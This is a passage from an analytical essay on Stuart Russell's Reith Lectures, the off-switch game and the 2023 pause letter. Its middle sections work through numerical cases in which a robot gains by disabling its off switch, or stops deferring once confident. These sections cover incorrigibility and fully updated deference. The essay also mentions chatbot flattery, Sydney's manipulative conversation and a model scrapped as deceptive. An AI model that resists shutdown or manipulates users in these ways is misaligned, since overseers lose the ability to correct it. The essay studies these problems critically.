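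These numbers are invented, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved the general pattern. If the human never errs, waiting is at least as good as the robot's other options, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. A robot that is certain is indifferent to waiting if the human never errs, and prefers to disable the switch if the human might stop a good action.

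The result also depends on the human pressing the switch for a reason. Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.8 to the papers being rubbish, so that acting is worth 20, but lightning triggers the switch at random half the time. Waiting would then be worth only 10, because the interruption carries no information about the papers. The robot would therefore protect itself against lightning but still defer to its owner.

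### How good does the human have to be?

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues allowed for human error, but only of a rather convenient kind, because their human makes mistakes mostly when little is at stake. Under their formula, an owner who wrongly stops the robot from throwing out rubbish a tenth of the time, with 40 at stake, would wrongly let it destroy the letters only about one time in 28, with 60 at stake. Waiting for her would be worth about 20.7, a little more than waiting for an owner who errs a tenth of the time in both cases.

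People often make their worst decisions when the stakes are high, because those situations tend to be unfamiliar and frightening. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls the original model's assumptions about human error and the robot's beliefs "typically not realistic", and extends the model to any pattern of error and any beliefs. The model is still manageable without those assumptions because the robot's choice depends on only five statistics, but the robot doesn't always defer.

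In the papers' example, how much the robot gains by asking its owner and waiting for an answer depends heavily on the owner's judgement. If the owner's error rate rises from a tenth to a half, the gain falls from 19.2 to 0. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors describe a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. A child that young could not judge whether the car was driving badly, so they think the car should not let her switch it off.

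Superhuman AI could put adults in the toddler's position. In *Conceptual Research on AI Safety*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer imagines asking a dog whether the family should move to Japan or Turkey. The dog can tell you whether it wants dinner or a walk, but it knows nothing about either country and would understand little even after the move. Conitzer thinks people might be equally unable to give useful feedback on the decisions of a far more capable AI, even if the AI asked for it.

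This is a serious difficulty for Russell because his remedy is meant for such machines. Asking people may still be useful, since the AI could learn what they value without expecting them to assess its plans, just as the dog's owner can learn from its behaviour that it hates long journeys. But this is an argument for watching people, while the off-switch game needs them to know when to press the switch.

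### Where does the prior come from?

The other condition is that the robot starts with reasonable beliefs. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell says that assistance games benefit the human "under certain assumptions about the support and bias of the robot's prior". The support of a prior is the set of possibilities it gives some probability to. If the robot from the first lecture gave zero probability to its owner loving her cat, it could not learn that she does by watching her cuddle the cat, because updating multiplies the starting probability by the strength of the evidence, and zero times anything is zero.

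A prior can also include the truth but give it too little weight. Suppose that 40 per cent of the boxes in people's attics contain treasured letters, but the robot's makers have given it a prior of only 1 per cent. By its own calculation, acting is worth 39 and waiting about 35.6, so it acts. In reality, acting is worth 0 and waiting 19.2. The robot is still trying to satisfy its owner's preferences and is still slightly uncertain about them, but the theorem guarantees only that it will do what looks best given its own beliefs.

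The makers can't fix this by making every robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot with no idea what its owner wants can't tell which actions to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found a trade-off: an overconfident machine will be difficult to correct, and an underconfident one will be ineffective. Uncertainty reduces usefulness more steeply when the machine has more actions to choose from, so the problem is probably worst for general-purpose AI.

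### What listeners took from the lecture

Neither Fitton nor the World Socialist Movement mentions a near-rational person or a correct prior. Both accounts are short, so Russell may have said more than they recorded. The points these two listeners chose to write down were the principles, the machine's uncertainty and its willingness to be switched off.

Both accounts also make the remedy sound more certain than the mathematics supports. Fitton quotes Russell as saying that machines which know they don't know the objective "would solve the control problem", though the post misdates a quotation from Turing, so its quotation of Russell may not be exact either. In the World Socialist Movement's summary, the machine "must always allow itself to be switched off". The off-switch game gives the machine a reason to allow this while it is uncertain and trusts the person's judgement. Guaranteeing that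 it always does so would require something else, such as a rule or a physical lock.

Russell has been more cautious in writing and with academic audiences. The abstract of a talk he gave in the University of Oxford's *Ethics in AI Colloquium* describes assistance games as an approach that "seems promising" and mentions open questions.

The difficulty of the conditions for general audiences doesn't fully explain the difference, since Russell included them in *How to make AI that works, for us*, an equation-free essay for the popular magazine Science Focus. He writes there that people act "roughly" in accordance with their preferences and that the results so far are for a simplified and idealised setting. He illustrates human error with a chess player who blunders, an example a radio audience could have followed as easily as the story of King Midas. The machine should not conclude that the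 player wanted to lose, so it needs some idea of how people make decisions, and Russell admits that "we are mostly in the dark" about this.

### What happens once the machine has learned enough?

The assistance game is supposed to make the robot learn, but the more it learns, the less it needs to ask. If the owner errs a tenth of the time, the robot in the example defers to her as long as it puts the probability that the box is rubbish below about 93 per cent. After watching her for a year, it might put that probability at 95 per cent. Acting would then be worth 35 and waiting 33.9, so the robot would throw out the box without asking.

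Critics have made this a standard objection. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) cites both an entry on the website Arbital, which calls it the "problem of fully updated deference", and Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018). A corrigible machine lets people correct it or switch it off, and Carey's title refers to the possibility that a machine playing an assistance game will not.

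Russell and his co-authors accept the mathematical point, and their graphs show the robot's incentive to defer falling to zero as its uncertainty does. They regard this as correct behaviour when the robot really knows better than the human, as in the case of the car and the toddler. If a robot knows exactly what its owner wants and she is about to stop it by mistake, it serves her wishes by carrying on.

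How sure the robot must be before it stops asking also depends on how bad a mistake would be. If throwing out the letters meant a loss of 6,000 instead of 60, the robot would keep asking until it was about 99.93 per cent sure. A machine that recognised a risk of human extinction would need to be surer still. So the mathematics doesn't imply that a machine will ignore people on everything once it has learned a few habits.

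I find the objection strongest when the machine is confident and wrong.

A machine that is confident but wrong would ignore the switch when people need it to work. It would do so for the same reason as a machine that is confident and right, and nobody watching could tell the two apart.

The off-switch game also assumes that the human is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that with other sources a robot might disable its switch, learn what it needs, and only then decide. If the robot could read through the papers and work out with certainty whether the owner would miss them, doing so would be worth 24, compared with 19.2 for asking a fallible owner. A robot that calculated she might switch it off before it finished reading would have a reason to disable the switch first, even though it was still uncertain about what she wanted.

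Russell's essays give a partial answer. People's preferences change with age and experience, so a machine that understood this would never finish learning them. He also lists extensions of the assistance game to people who are imperfectly rational or do not know their own preferences. But the decision to defer depends on the particular action, and a machine can remain uncertain about a person's preferences in general while being 95 per cent sure of their preference about one box of papers. Russell would need to show that the machine stays uncertain about the actions that matter most.

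### Does the remedy reach large language models?

Large language models (LLMs), the basis of chatbots such as ChatGPT, are trained on vast amounts of text to continue it. Engineers did not build them to play assistance games. An LLM contains no list of possible human payoff functions with a probability next to each, so nobody can check whether the prior is reasonable. The remedy would fit much more easily into the logic-based systems that Russell expected the field to return to, because engineers can analyse what such systems know. In Science Focus, Russell reported that colleagues had successfully applied the remedy to self-driving cars interacting with human drivers, a far narrower problem than answering any question a user might type.

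Chatbots learn from people's reactions, which looks a little like Russell's third principle. In *TI pioneer*, an interview with the Estonian public broadcaster ERR, he argues that the result is flattery. Companies use reinforcement learning to train chatbots to please the user, so the chatbots give the answers people expect, even false ones. This is the standard model, with approval as the fixed objective. A machine in an assistance game would instead treat approval as evidence of what the user wants. A user may like hearing that her business plan is brilliant and still not want to lose her savings, so the machine would have a reason to tell her about any flaw in the plan.

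Russell told ERR that a system never fully certain of its goal could prevent such falsehoods, provided it served all humanity and not just one user. The second part of this proposal brings back a problem he had described in Science Focus. In his example, Harriet comes home hungry and asks her altruistic robot, Robbie, to make dinner. Robbie tells her that people in Somalia need help more urgently, and leaves. Few customers would pay for such a robot, and Russell considers how to weigh different people's preferences one of the main unsolved questions.

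A company could train an LLM to ask when it is unsure and to stop when told. That might make it safer, but the theorem would not apply. The theorem is about a machine that calculates the expected value of each option and picks the best, whereas the LLM would have learned to imitate deference from examples and might not defer in an unfamiliar situation. Conitzer asks whether researchers move between theories of abstract superintelligence and today's LLMs "a bit too easily". Treating the theorem as a guarantee about an LLM would be an example.

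The off-switch game was about giving a machine a reason to leave its off switch alone, but Russell no longer seems to rely only on that. He told ERR that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, need a universal kill switch, although it would be technically difficult to build. This switch would have to work even on a machine with no reason to leave it alone. Nobody can simply unplug a program that copies itself, so he wants a cryptographic stop code that a dangerous model could not crack, disable or delete from its copies.

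### Why Russell regrets the word "alignment"

In October 2026 Russell spoke to The Information, a technology news site, about the goal of aligning AI. OpenAI had just scrapped the model it planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra, after tests showed that it was deceptive and otherwise misaligned. "I think it's about time," Russell said in the site's article *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*.

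According to InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the interview, Russell says he first used the term "alignment" for AI's goals in 2014 and now regrets it. He thinks the term has led people to believe that the only solution is a machine that knows exactly what they want, which he considers impossible. The term also suggests that engineers can align a system once and then leave it to run.

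He contrasted this with the robots of earlier decades. When a robot could only move around a laboratory, people could tell it to go to the lift or fetch a visitor and foresee most of what might happen. They can't foresee as much for a system that has many more abilities and acts in the outside world, so a fixed objective that was harmless in the laboratory becomes dangerous.

Russell had made much the same argument in 2021, although the headline sounds like a retreat from his remedy. Assistance games are meant for machines that don't know exactly what people want. But he and his co-authors did use the word "alignment" in 2016, when they wrote that the model formalised the "value alignment problem". He has good reason to regret the word if people now take it as a promise that machines will have perfect knowledge of what people want.

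His point about unattainable knowledge also applies to the prior. If nobody can write down everything people care about, it is unclear how anyone can list possible preferences and be sure the right ones are included. Writing the list is easier, because it can be very broad and nobody has to identify the correct entry. But a broader list leaves the machine with more to learn before it is useful, and the machine's makers would be under commercial pressure to shorten the list.

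## How did audiences, the press and critics respond to the lectures?

Russell took questions from the audience after each lecture, and the BBC broadcast the discussion along with the talk. Prospect reported that the London audience included the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom is known for his own version of the King Midas problem, in which a super-intelligent machine told to make as many paperclips as possible takes the Earth apart for raw material. The Manchester lecture on weapons has the best record of who spoke, because Scott timed the speakers.

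### Questions from the hall in Manchester

Russell spoke for 42 minutes and 41 seconds, about 74 per cent of the programme, while ten members of the audience spoke for just over seven minutes in total. Three of the ten worked in defence: Air Commodore David Rowland of the Ministry of Defence, Steven Meers, who headed the AI laboratory at the government's defence research agency, and Keith Dear of Fujitsu's defence business. Together, these three spoke for 4 minutes and 43 seconds, roughly two-thirds of the audience's time.

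Scott thinks the discussion made a one-sided talk look like a debate. He asks who chose the questioners and what the BBC might have cut before broadcast. Those are fair questions, but airtime is a poor measure of how hard an audience pressed a speaker, because a good objection can take twenty seconds and the answer usually takes longer. Scott does not report what anyone asked or how Russell replied. Scott's figures show only that people who worked on military AI had a chance to challenge Russell.

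Listeners heard briefly from an air commodore and the head of a defence laboratory. This weakens another of Scott's complaints, that by choosing a lecturer from outside the armed forces, the BBC encouraged the myth that the forces give no thought to these issues.

Scott makes a better case against how the BBC presented the lecture. The BBC promised a talk on the future role of AI in warfare, but Russell argued against one kind of weapon. He had campaigned against such weapons for years and had promoted a 2021 sequel to *Slaughterbots*. The BBC's guidelines allow a speaker to present one perspective on a subject as long as the audience can tell that the views are personal, and Scott thinks Russell's position should have been clear from the start. The complaint is more about the BBC than about Russell, and Scott accepts that a campaigner may still be right.

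### What the press passed on

Russell wanted the lectures to frighten people a little. Asked what reaction he hoped for in a BBC News interview about the Reith Lectures, headlined "AI and why people should be scared", he said that "a little bit of fear is appropriate". He meant the kind of fear people ought to have about the climate, which makes them act before it is too late, not a fear that their laptops will murder them. He also said he had rewritten his first drafts, which had been "much too pointy-headed", with too much about the history of definitions of rationality.

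BBC News's interview with Russell reported that people might lose control of AI, but not that he blamed the practice of giving machines fixed objectives. The interview introduced the series as being about an existential threat from machines more powerful than humans. Russell said he was concerned because simple algorithms can have a large effect when billions of them are running, and because most experts think general-purpose AI is very likely within our lifetimes or our children's. He added that rivalry between superpowers could lead to the worst possible outcome.

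The Guardian interviewed Russell a month before the first broadcast. Davis (2021), *‘Yeah, we’re spooked’*, took its headline from Russell's answer when asked whether AI researchers had become alarmed by their own success. Beneath it, the Guardian told readers that the field had to grow up quickly to ensure that humans remain in control. Davis also reported Russell's point that a machine can be dangerous without surpassing people at everything. His example was the claim that social media algorithms manipulate their users, for which he had offered less evidence than for his other examples.

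Shorter notices gave even less of the argument. Mail Online's listing, *The Reith Lectures Radio 4, 9am* (2021), described the lectures as being about AI's impact on people's lives and did not mention control. The New Statesman called the series "funny, accessible and deeply terrifying", but its reviewer opened with a joke about robot overlords, an image Russell had tried to dispel. The Church Times reviewer, in *Radio review* (2021), was less alarmed and thought the study of AI raised questions that could inform "the philosophy of the everyday".

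In a much fuller account, Prospect's writer explained how a machine with the wrong objective could cause a disaster and set out Russell's three principles. The writer judged that Russell was neither too optimistic nor a prophet of doom, but doubted parts of his argument.

### Would an intelligent machine make such a stupid mistake?

Prospect contrasted the lectures with an objection from the cognitive scientist Steven Pinker, who finds such disaster stories illogical. He argues that they assume people clever enough to build an all-powerful machine would be foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it, and that a machine brilliant enough to rewire brains would cause havoc through an elementary misunderstanding.

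The reply to Mitchell's objection to *Human Compatible* also applies to the part about misunderstanding. A machine can know what people care about and still give it no weight. Pinker's point about testing is harder to answer, because engineers do test their machines. But tests reveal only the failures testers think to look for. For example, the robot that cooked the cat would have passed any test in a kitchen with meat in the fridge.

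Prospect's writer doubted that Pinker was right and raised a different difficulty. Russell described general-purpose AI as having all of humanity's knowledge and skills "and more besides". The writer objected that this treats a mind as a set of abilities that engineers can add or leave out, which no known mind is. A machine with every human ability might also need feelings and empathy, and perhaps consciousness, in which case people would owe it moral consideration. The philosopher Daniel Dennett has argued that people want tools from AI, and the writer asked why one machine should design bridges, run elections and teach children to read.

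In the BBC News interview, Russell imagined a town that needs a new school. Machines would get the permits, talk to the head teacher about the design and put up the building, all within a week. Whoever coordinates this work needs some grasp of many different skills. A person could still do that using a set of narrow tools. The school would take longer, but people would keep control of the project without any new theory of AI. Russell predicts that economic pressure will lead companies to build general-purpose machines anyway, but that doesn't settle whether anyone needs them.

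### Objections to the weapons lecture

The political theorist Alex Leveringhaus responded on the day of the broadcast, in the University of Surrey's *Reith lectures miss the point in debate about AI in the military* (2021). He agreed with Russell's warning about weapons that use AI, and that one could make a case for banning small autonomous weapons aimed at people. He did not accept that they were comparable to landmines or weapons of mass destruction. He argued that people can misuse any weapon to kill illegally and indiscriminately, so it was not evident that autonomous ones posed a special problem.

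Leveringhaus's argument does not address Russell's main point, that a few people could launch autonomous weapons in huge numbers. He would have to show that such swarms are impractical, or that existing weapons let so few people kill so many without destroying a city.

His argument was stronger when he asked how autonomous weapons differ from the automated ones that armed forces already use legally. Both let a force attack from a distance without a person directly supervising. A ban would need to distinguish, for example, a drone that hunts people from a ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles by itself, and countries have struggled to agree on a definition. He also pointed out that soldiers' lives matter as well as civilians', and that AI might help protect them.

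Leveringhaus and Scott both thought Russell had left out too much. Leveringhaus worried about places that robots can reach more easily than people. He thought AI could speed up the militarisation of space and allow wars over resources at the poles or in the deep ocean. Scott expected more mundane uses of AI in the near future. Most soldiers do not fight, and he cited figures in which combat troops made up only 11 per cent of US Army strength in Iraq in 2005. Western armies are bound by law and buy equipment slowly, so he thought they were more likely to use AI for supply lorries than for killer drones. He had seen no desire to use autonomous weapons in battle in his conversations with members of the British military working on cyber operations.

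Scott argues against a ban on the grounds that adversaries will be less scrupulous and that stopping research on these weapons would prevent researchers from learning how to defeat them. But a treaty can ban a weapon and still allow work on defences, as the convention on biological weapons does. Scott is also inconsistent about the urgency. He accepts that a Kargu drone had already been used in Libya, but later, in his conclusion, refers to a possibly "non-existent threat". If unscrupulous states and terrorists are the most likely users, Russell was right to concentrate on them in the lecture, and the remaining disagreement is about whether a treaty would restrain them. Russell thought a treaty would make the weapons harder to obtain, a possibility Scott does not discuss.

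### Corporations, capitalism and work

In the first lecture, Russell had compared corporations to profit-maximising algorithms and said that "we" wrote their rules and should change them. The Socialist Standard, a British socialist magazine, discussed the comparison in its *Pathfinders* column, signed PJS. The columnist called the lectures "excellent" and thought Russell had made a telling observation about companies, such as those in the fossil fuel industry, that pursue a fixed objective and ignore the harm to everyone else. "But why only certain industries?" PJS asked. The columnist argued that capitalism as a whole works this way, destroying humans and the planet in the pursuit of profit without hating either.

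The question is slightly unfair to Russell, because his remark, as the World Socialist Movement summarises it, covers corporations in general. PJS disagrees with him about who can change the rules. PJS argues that private owners keep science and technology to themselves, so people cannot make AI democratic until they have made production democratic. In PJS's view, worldwide rules for AI would be feasible only under common ownership.

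Russell's "we" does obscure the fact that most people have never written a rule for a corporation, and that large companies spend heavily on influencing those who do. A company that can block the laws meant to restrain it is rather like a robot that can disable its off switch. But common ownership wouldn't remove the King Midas problem. A state planner who orders a steelworks to produce as many tonnes as possible has also given it an incomplete objective, and the steelworks may pollute the river beside it just as much.

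The PJS column presented Russell's remedy more favourably than the mathematics justifies. It reported Russell as arguing that "it wouldn't be that difficult" to stop an AI from killing everyone to make paperclips, because programmers could simply build in uncertainty about what people want. Like other listeners' accounts of the fourth lecture, it left out the conditions about human judgement and the machine's starting beliefs.

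John Naughton, writing in the Observer, took the comparison with corporations further still. He argued that people already live with super-intelligent machines, because a corporation such as Facebook has more collective brainpower than any individual, great wealth, a lifespan longer than a human's and one overriding objective, to increase shareholder value. The comparison makes a distant danger easier to picture, but a corporation consists of people, who can object, resign or go to the police, and it makes decisions at roughly human speed. Governments that have trouble controlling companies would probably have more trouble with machines that lacked these limits.

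The third lecture, on work, drew objections from people with very different politics. Share Radio, a British station that promotes what it calls "disintermediated egalitarian capitalism", found Russell's conclusions discouraging. It described his scenario as one in which very few people own the wealth that machines produce and most other people live on a universal basic income. PJS also rejected a basic income, calling it unworkable, though Russell had not presented it as a good outcome.

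Prospect's writer thought it "historically illiterate" to expect either mass unemployment or total leisure, because new technology changes what a society wants and does as well as who does the work. The car, for example, did far more than replace the horse. But there is no historical precedent to show whether general-purpose AI would leave people other jobs to move to, since no earlier machine could do almost everything.

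The Association for Progressive Communications (APC), a network of groups that campaign on internet policy, was more worried about the years before general AI arrives. It warned against contrasting today's narrow AI with a distant general AI "as if there was no intervening time". It argued that decisions made in that period would limit later choices, including whether public services used AI to improve their work or to cut costs. Later events have supported this criticism. ChatGPT, released less than a year after the last broadcast, was neither a narrow tool like a chess program nor a general-purpose AI in Russell's sense.

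APC also found the ending of the series too optimistic. Russell wanted machines to take account of people's differing needs, which governments and companies seldom manage. He also expected countries to cooperate because they would gain more by sharing than by competing. APC doubted this, given the rivalry between the United States and China, and pointed out that most countries in the global South have little say over new technology.

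### Who used the lectures?

Many people who shared the lectures chose the part closest to their own interests. On the day of the first broadcast, McCarty (2021), in *2021 BBC Reith Lectures on AI*, recommended them to a mailing list for scholars who use computers in the humanities. The Salisbury branch of the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, in *Reith Lecture* (2021), circulated the weapons lecture the day after its broadcast. The branch also advertised a companion series in which the broadcasters Adam Rutherford and Hannah Fry discussed each lecture with other experts, including Ulrike Franke of the European Council on Foreign Relations on weapons.

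A podcast host at the World Economic Forum told Russell that listening to the lectures had made him feel like an expert on AI. *AI and Society* (2022), an issue of the journal *Daedalus*, opens with a scene about a conscious machine from the film *Ex Machina*, although Russell had told his listeners that consciousness was irrelevant. It then quotes Russell on the biggest event in human history. Neither example is good evidence of independent influence, because Russell had sat on the Forum's AI council since 2018 and had an essay in the same issue of *Daedalus*.

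These responses show that the lectures found interested listeners, but not how many people heard them or changed their minds. There is especially little evidence of how people spoke about the series after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. *Living with AI*, an undated post on the designer Brendan Dawes's website, recommends a later talk by Russell on recent developments. It calls the lectures "fascinating" and introduces him as a "Reith lecturer", so the series had at least become one of his credentials.

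The clearest sign of official interest came on 15 June 2023, when a House of Lords committee on AI in weapons systems called Russell to give evidence. UK Parliament's *Lords Committee takes evidence on the responsible development of AI weapon systems* (2023) identifies him as a Berkeley professor. The committee may have known of the Manchester lecture, but he had campaigned on autonomous weapons for a decade and was an obvious witness without it. The committee wanted to hear how countries could develop such weapons responsibly, whereas Russell had asked his radio audience to support a ban.

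## What did the pause letter ask for, and what did it achieve?

In March 2023 OpenAI launched GPT-4, its most capable large language model yet. Later that month the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training of anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and Russell was one of its best-known signatories. Unlike his Reith Lectures, which tried to change how people think about AI, the letter made a specific demand with a time limit, so anyone could see whether the laboratories met it.

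### The request

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop "the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4" immediately and for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and include every major developer. If the laboratories could not arrange this quickly, the letter said, governments should "institute a moratorium".

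The letter asked laboratories and independent experts to use the pause to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. Any system that followed the protocols would have to be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Meanwhile, developers would help politicians set up new regulators, track large concentrations of computing power, watermark synthetic content and make companies liable for harm.

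The signatories complained that laboratories were in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that nobody, including their makers, could understand, predict or reliably control. They asked whether people should let machines spread propaganda, automate fulfilling jobs, or become minds that might eventually "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". They argued that unelected technology executives should not settle such questions. OpenAI had written that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and the signatories agreed, adding that this point had already come.

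The letter leaves out Russell's own diagnosis. *Human Compatible* is one of twelve works in the first footnote, but the letter never mentions fixed objectives or machines that are uncertain about what people want. A reader would have learned that AI is dangerous because it is opaque and companies are rushing, a simpler argument than the one Russell had made on the radio.

The letter also didn't say how to tell whether a model was "more powerful" than GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggested measuring the computation used in training, so that a pause could apply to every training run above some threshold. Such a rule would be easy to state but also fairly easy to get around. If researchers found a training method that needed half the computation, a laboratory could stay below the threshold and still build a model that would previously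 have exceeded it.

### Who wrote it and who signed it

According to the FAQs, the institute's staff wrote the letter "in consultation with AI experts such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell" and the heads of several non-profit organisations. Bengio is a Montreal computer scientist who won the Turing Award, the field's highest honour. The other signatories learned of the letter only when the institute asked them to sign. Russell therefore did more than sign, but the institute does not say what he contributed, and there is no evidence that he wrote any of the text. In *An Open Letter Asks AI Researchers To Reconsider Responsibilities*, an April 2023 interview on the American radio programme Science Friday, he called the letter "the petition that we are making".

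The letter is dated 22 March. Someone shared it on social media before the institute was ready, and people maliciously added the names of others who had not signed. Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March, and the institute counted 27,565 by 5 May. *Why They're Worried*, by two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), gives a figure of more than 50,000 for about the same time, which is hard to reconcile with the institute's count.

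The institute's list of prominent names includes Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Vincent Conitzer, a few researchers at DeepMind and Emad Mostaque, who ran the image-generation company Stability AI, also signed. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who could have started the pause themselves, are not on the list.

### Training or release?

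In an interview that the World Economic Forum published in August 2023, Russell complained that some people mistook the letter for a call to ban AI research. He said the signatories wanted a pause on developing and releasing more powerful models so that "regulation can catch up". He also told the Indian magazine Business Today that he was not asking for the AI revolution to stop.

Russell was right about research, since the signatories had written that they did not mean "a pause on AI development in general" and wanted more work on making existing systems accurate and trustworthy. But his later explanation gave the law a larger role than the letter did. The letter asked laboratories and outside experts to write protocols during the pause, while work on regulation went on in parallel. Russell's *Guardian* article of 2 April was closer to that explanation. According to *AI has much to offer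 humanity. It could also wreak terrible harm* (2023), a summary from his own research centre, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, he argued that governments must step in if big technology companies refuse to see the risks.

A larger difference is that the letter asked companies to pause training, while Russell spoke of deployment. On Science Friday, he said the letter asked for sensible precautions "before you get to deploy a system" that will affect millions or billions of people, and he called this the real reason for the moratorium. Business Today's *AI guru Prof Stuart Russell explains why he signed a letter* also reported that the signatories wanted a pause in deployment.

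A company that may train a model but not release it can still use the model internally, and thieves can still steal it. Limits on training therefore address the fear that a machine will escape control, while limits on release address the fear that a chatbot will give the public dangerous advice. Russell's main example on Science Friday was a Belgian man who reportedly killed himself after conversations with a chatbot. The letter would not have taken that chatbot, or GPT-4, off the market, even if every laboratory had obeyed it.

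Russell also distinguished between existing and future systems. He told Science Friday that current models did not present "apocalyptic risks of taking over the world", as far as anyone knew, because they seemed to have fundamental limits on planning. He told the World Economic Forum that he was more worried about misuse. Someone could, he said, have a model read a person's social media posts and write an article to weaken that person's support for Ukraine, then repeat this for "a million people before lunch". If it worked one time in ten, they could target 50 million more people in the afternoon.

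Russell wanted to stop at GPT-4 because nobody knew what the next model would be able to do. In a *Guardian* article that Struckman and Kupiec quote, he warned that it is "hard to say" future releases won't be able to carry out complex plans. They also recount that when Russell asked Sébastien Bubeck, the first author of a GPT-4 study cited in the letter, whether the model had developed internal goals, Bubeck answered, "We have no idea."

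Russell suggested that an LLM might acquire such goals when engineers train it to imitate human writing. People write with goals in mind, such as winning an election or persuading someone to marry them, and a machine with similar goals would probably imitate their writing better. His example was Sydney, the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine, which spent pages trying to persuade the journalist Kevin Roose to leave his wife. When Roose changed the subject to buying a rake, Sydney gave him some advice and then declared its love again.

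This differs from the King Midas problem, because nobody at Microsoft had asked Sydney to break up a marriage. It is also a better reason to distrust LLMs than the story of the robot and the cat, which depends on an objective someone chose. But the evidence was thin, because Roose had encouraged Sydney to show its dark side, and a system that only predicts text might keep declaring love because the conversation already contained several such declarations. Russell accepted that other explanations were possible.

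### Did anyone pause?

No laboratory announced that it would meet the letter's terms. When the World Economic Forum's interviewer raised this with Russell, he called it "up for debate". He mentioned that OpenAI had said it would not be training GPT-5, and that China had announced regulations requiring AI systems to output true information. Since LLMs often produce falsehoods, he thought a company would have to take its model off the market or break the rule "every two seconds".

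Neither OpenAI's plans nor China's regulations amounted to the pause the signatories had asked for. OpenAI had described its own plans, which it could change at any time, whereas the letter called for a commitment that covered every major developer and that outsiders could verify. Russell did not know whether the letter had influenced China. Chinese companies have continued to release language models, so the regulations were not the ban that some people expected.

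In October 2025, The Decoder, a German technology site, judged that the letter had made headlines but "had no impact on the pace of the industry". This is a fair judgement on the demand for a pause, but it is harder to know what the laboratories would have done without the letter. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist who signed the letter, told Struckman and Kupiec that it gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. He thought they had slowed down, though he admitted that nobody could know.

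### What the public thought

In a YouGov (2023) survey of 20,810 US adults on 3 April, 69 per cent supported "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development" and 13 per cent opposed it. YouGov had first told respondents that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause because of "profound risks to society and humanity".

Respondents had heard only the signatories' side, so YouGov ran a second poll from 7 to 11 April, in which 1,000 US citizens were each randomly given one of three wordings. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, then asked 2,444 adults a more neutral question. The question attributed the proposal to "some" technology leaders, without giving a number, and added that others disagreed.

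| Poll in April 2023 | What respondents read first | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, first poll | Over 1,000 technology leaders want a pause and fear "profound risks" | 69% | 13% |
| YouGov, second poll | Nothing | 57% | 22% |
| YouGov, second poll | Same as in the first poll | 61% | 19% |
| YouGov, second poll | Same, plus critics who think the letter overstates the risks | 60% | 20% |
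| Rethink Priorities | Some technology leaders want a pause and others do not | 51% | 25% |

The three wordings in the second YouGov poll made no clear difference. About 333 people answered each version, so the margin of error is around five percentage points, more than the gap between 57 and 61 per cent. Across all five versions, supporters outnumbered opponents by at least two to one.

But the pollsters had asked about a vaguer proposal than the letter's. "Some kinds of AI development" could mean anything from chatbots to weapons, and respondents did not have to consider what they might lose. The pollsters also had not asked the same question before the letter appeared, so the polls can't show that the letter changed anyone's mind.

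Few people cared strongly about the subject either. Rethink Priorities estimated that 72 per cent of US adults worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives, and only 4 per cent chose it as the most likely cause of human extinction. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters three years later, 27 per cent thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent placed AI among their top two issues (Jain, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 2026). A politician who ignored the letter was therefore unlikely to lose many votes over it.

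### Why people signed

Struckman and Kupiec wanted to know whether the signatories believed in the letter. For a course at MIT, they emailed 143 early signatories and received 37 contributions, including 21 interviews. Almost none of the respondents had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, didn't believe that anyone who signed "would actually expect a six-month pause".

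Some signatories did not agree with the text. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates, another computer scientist, thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter.

The signatories interviewed by students had signed mainly to draw attention to their concerns. Some hoped to alert the public, and others wanted to push regulators to act or give developers an excuse to slow down. The roboticist Alan Winfield told the students that a thousand signatures would make no difference but regulators would. Joe Kwon, who works on making models behave predictably in new situations, said he would be happy with the publicity even if the moratorium failed.

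Their worries were just as varied. A few feared extinction, including James Koppel, who argued that people should not develop powerful AI if there is even a 1 per cent chance that it will wipe out humanity. Many worried more about false information, fraud, job losses or the growing power of a few companies. Vardi told the students that "doomsday is not upon us", but he expected phishing emails to become more convincing.

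The study is a student paper that was not peer reviewed, and roughly three-quarters of the people the students contacted did not reply. Most of the interviews took place in late April and early May, when it was already clear that the laboratories were not stopping, so some signatories may have been more hopeful in March than they later remembered.

Even so, the interviews suggest that not all of the 30,000 signatories endorsed Russell's argument about control. They shared a belief that companies were moving too fast. This helped the letter attract so many of them, since people worried about phishing could sign it alongside people worried about extinction. But because their concerns differed, they had no common idea of what should happen next once the publicity faded.

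### Did the letter make governments receptive?

Russell was pleased with the response. He extended his story about the aliens who receive an out-of-office reply, telling TIME, "At the end of March, humanity returned to the office." He also said that governments had become receptive to the message that they needed to do something about safety.

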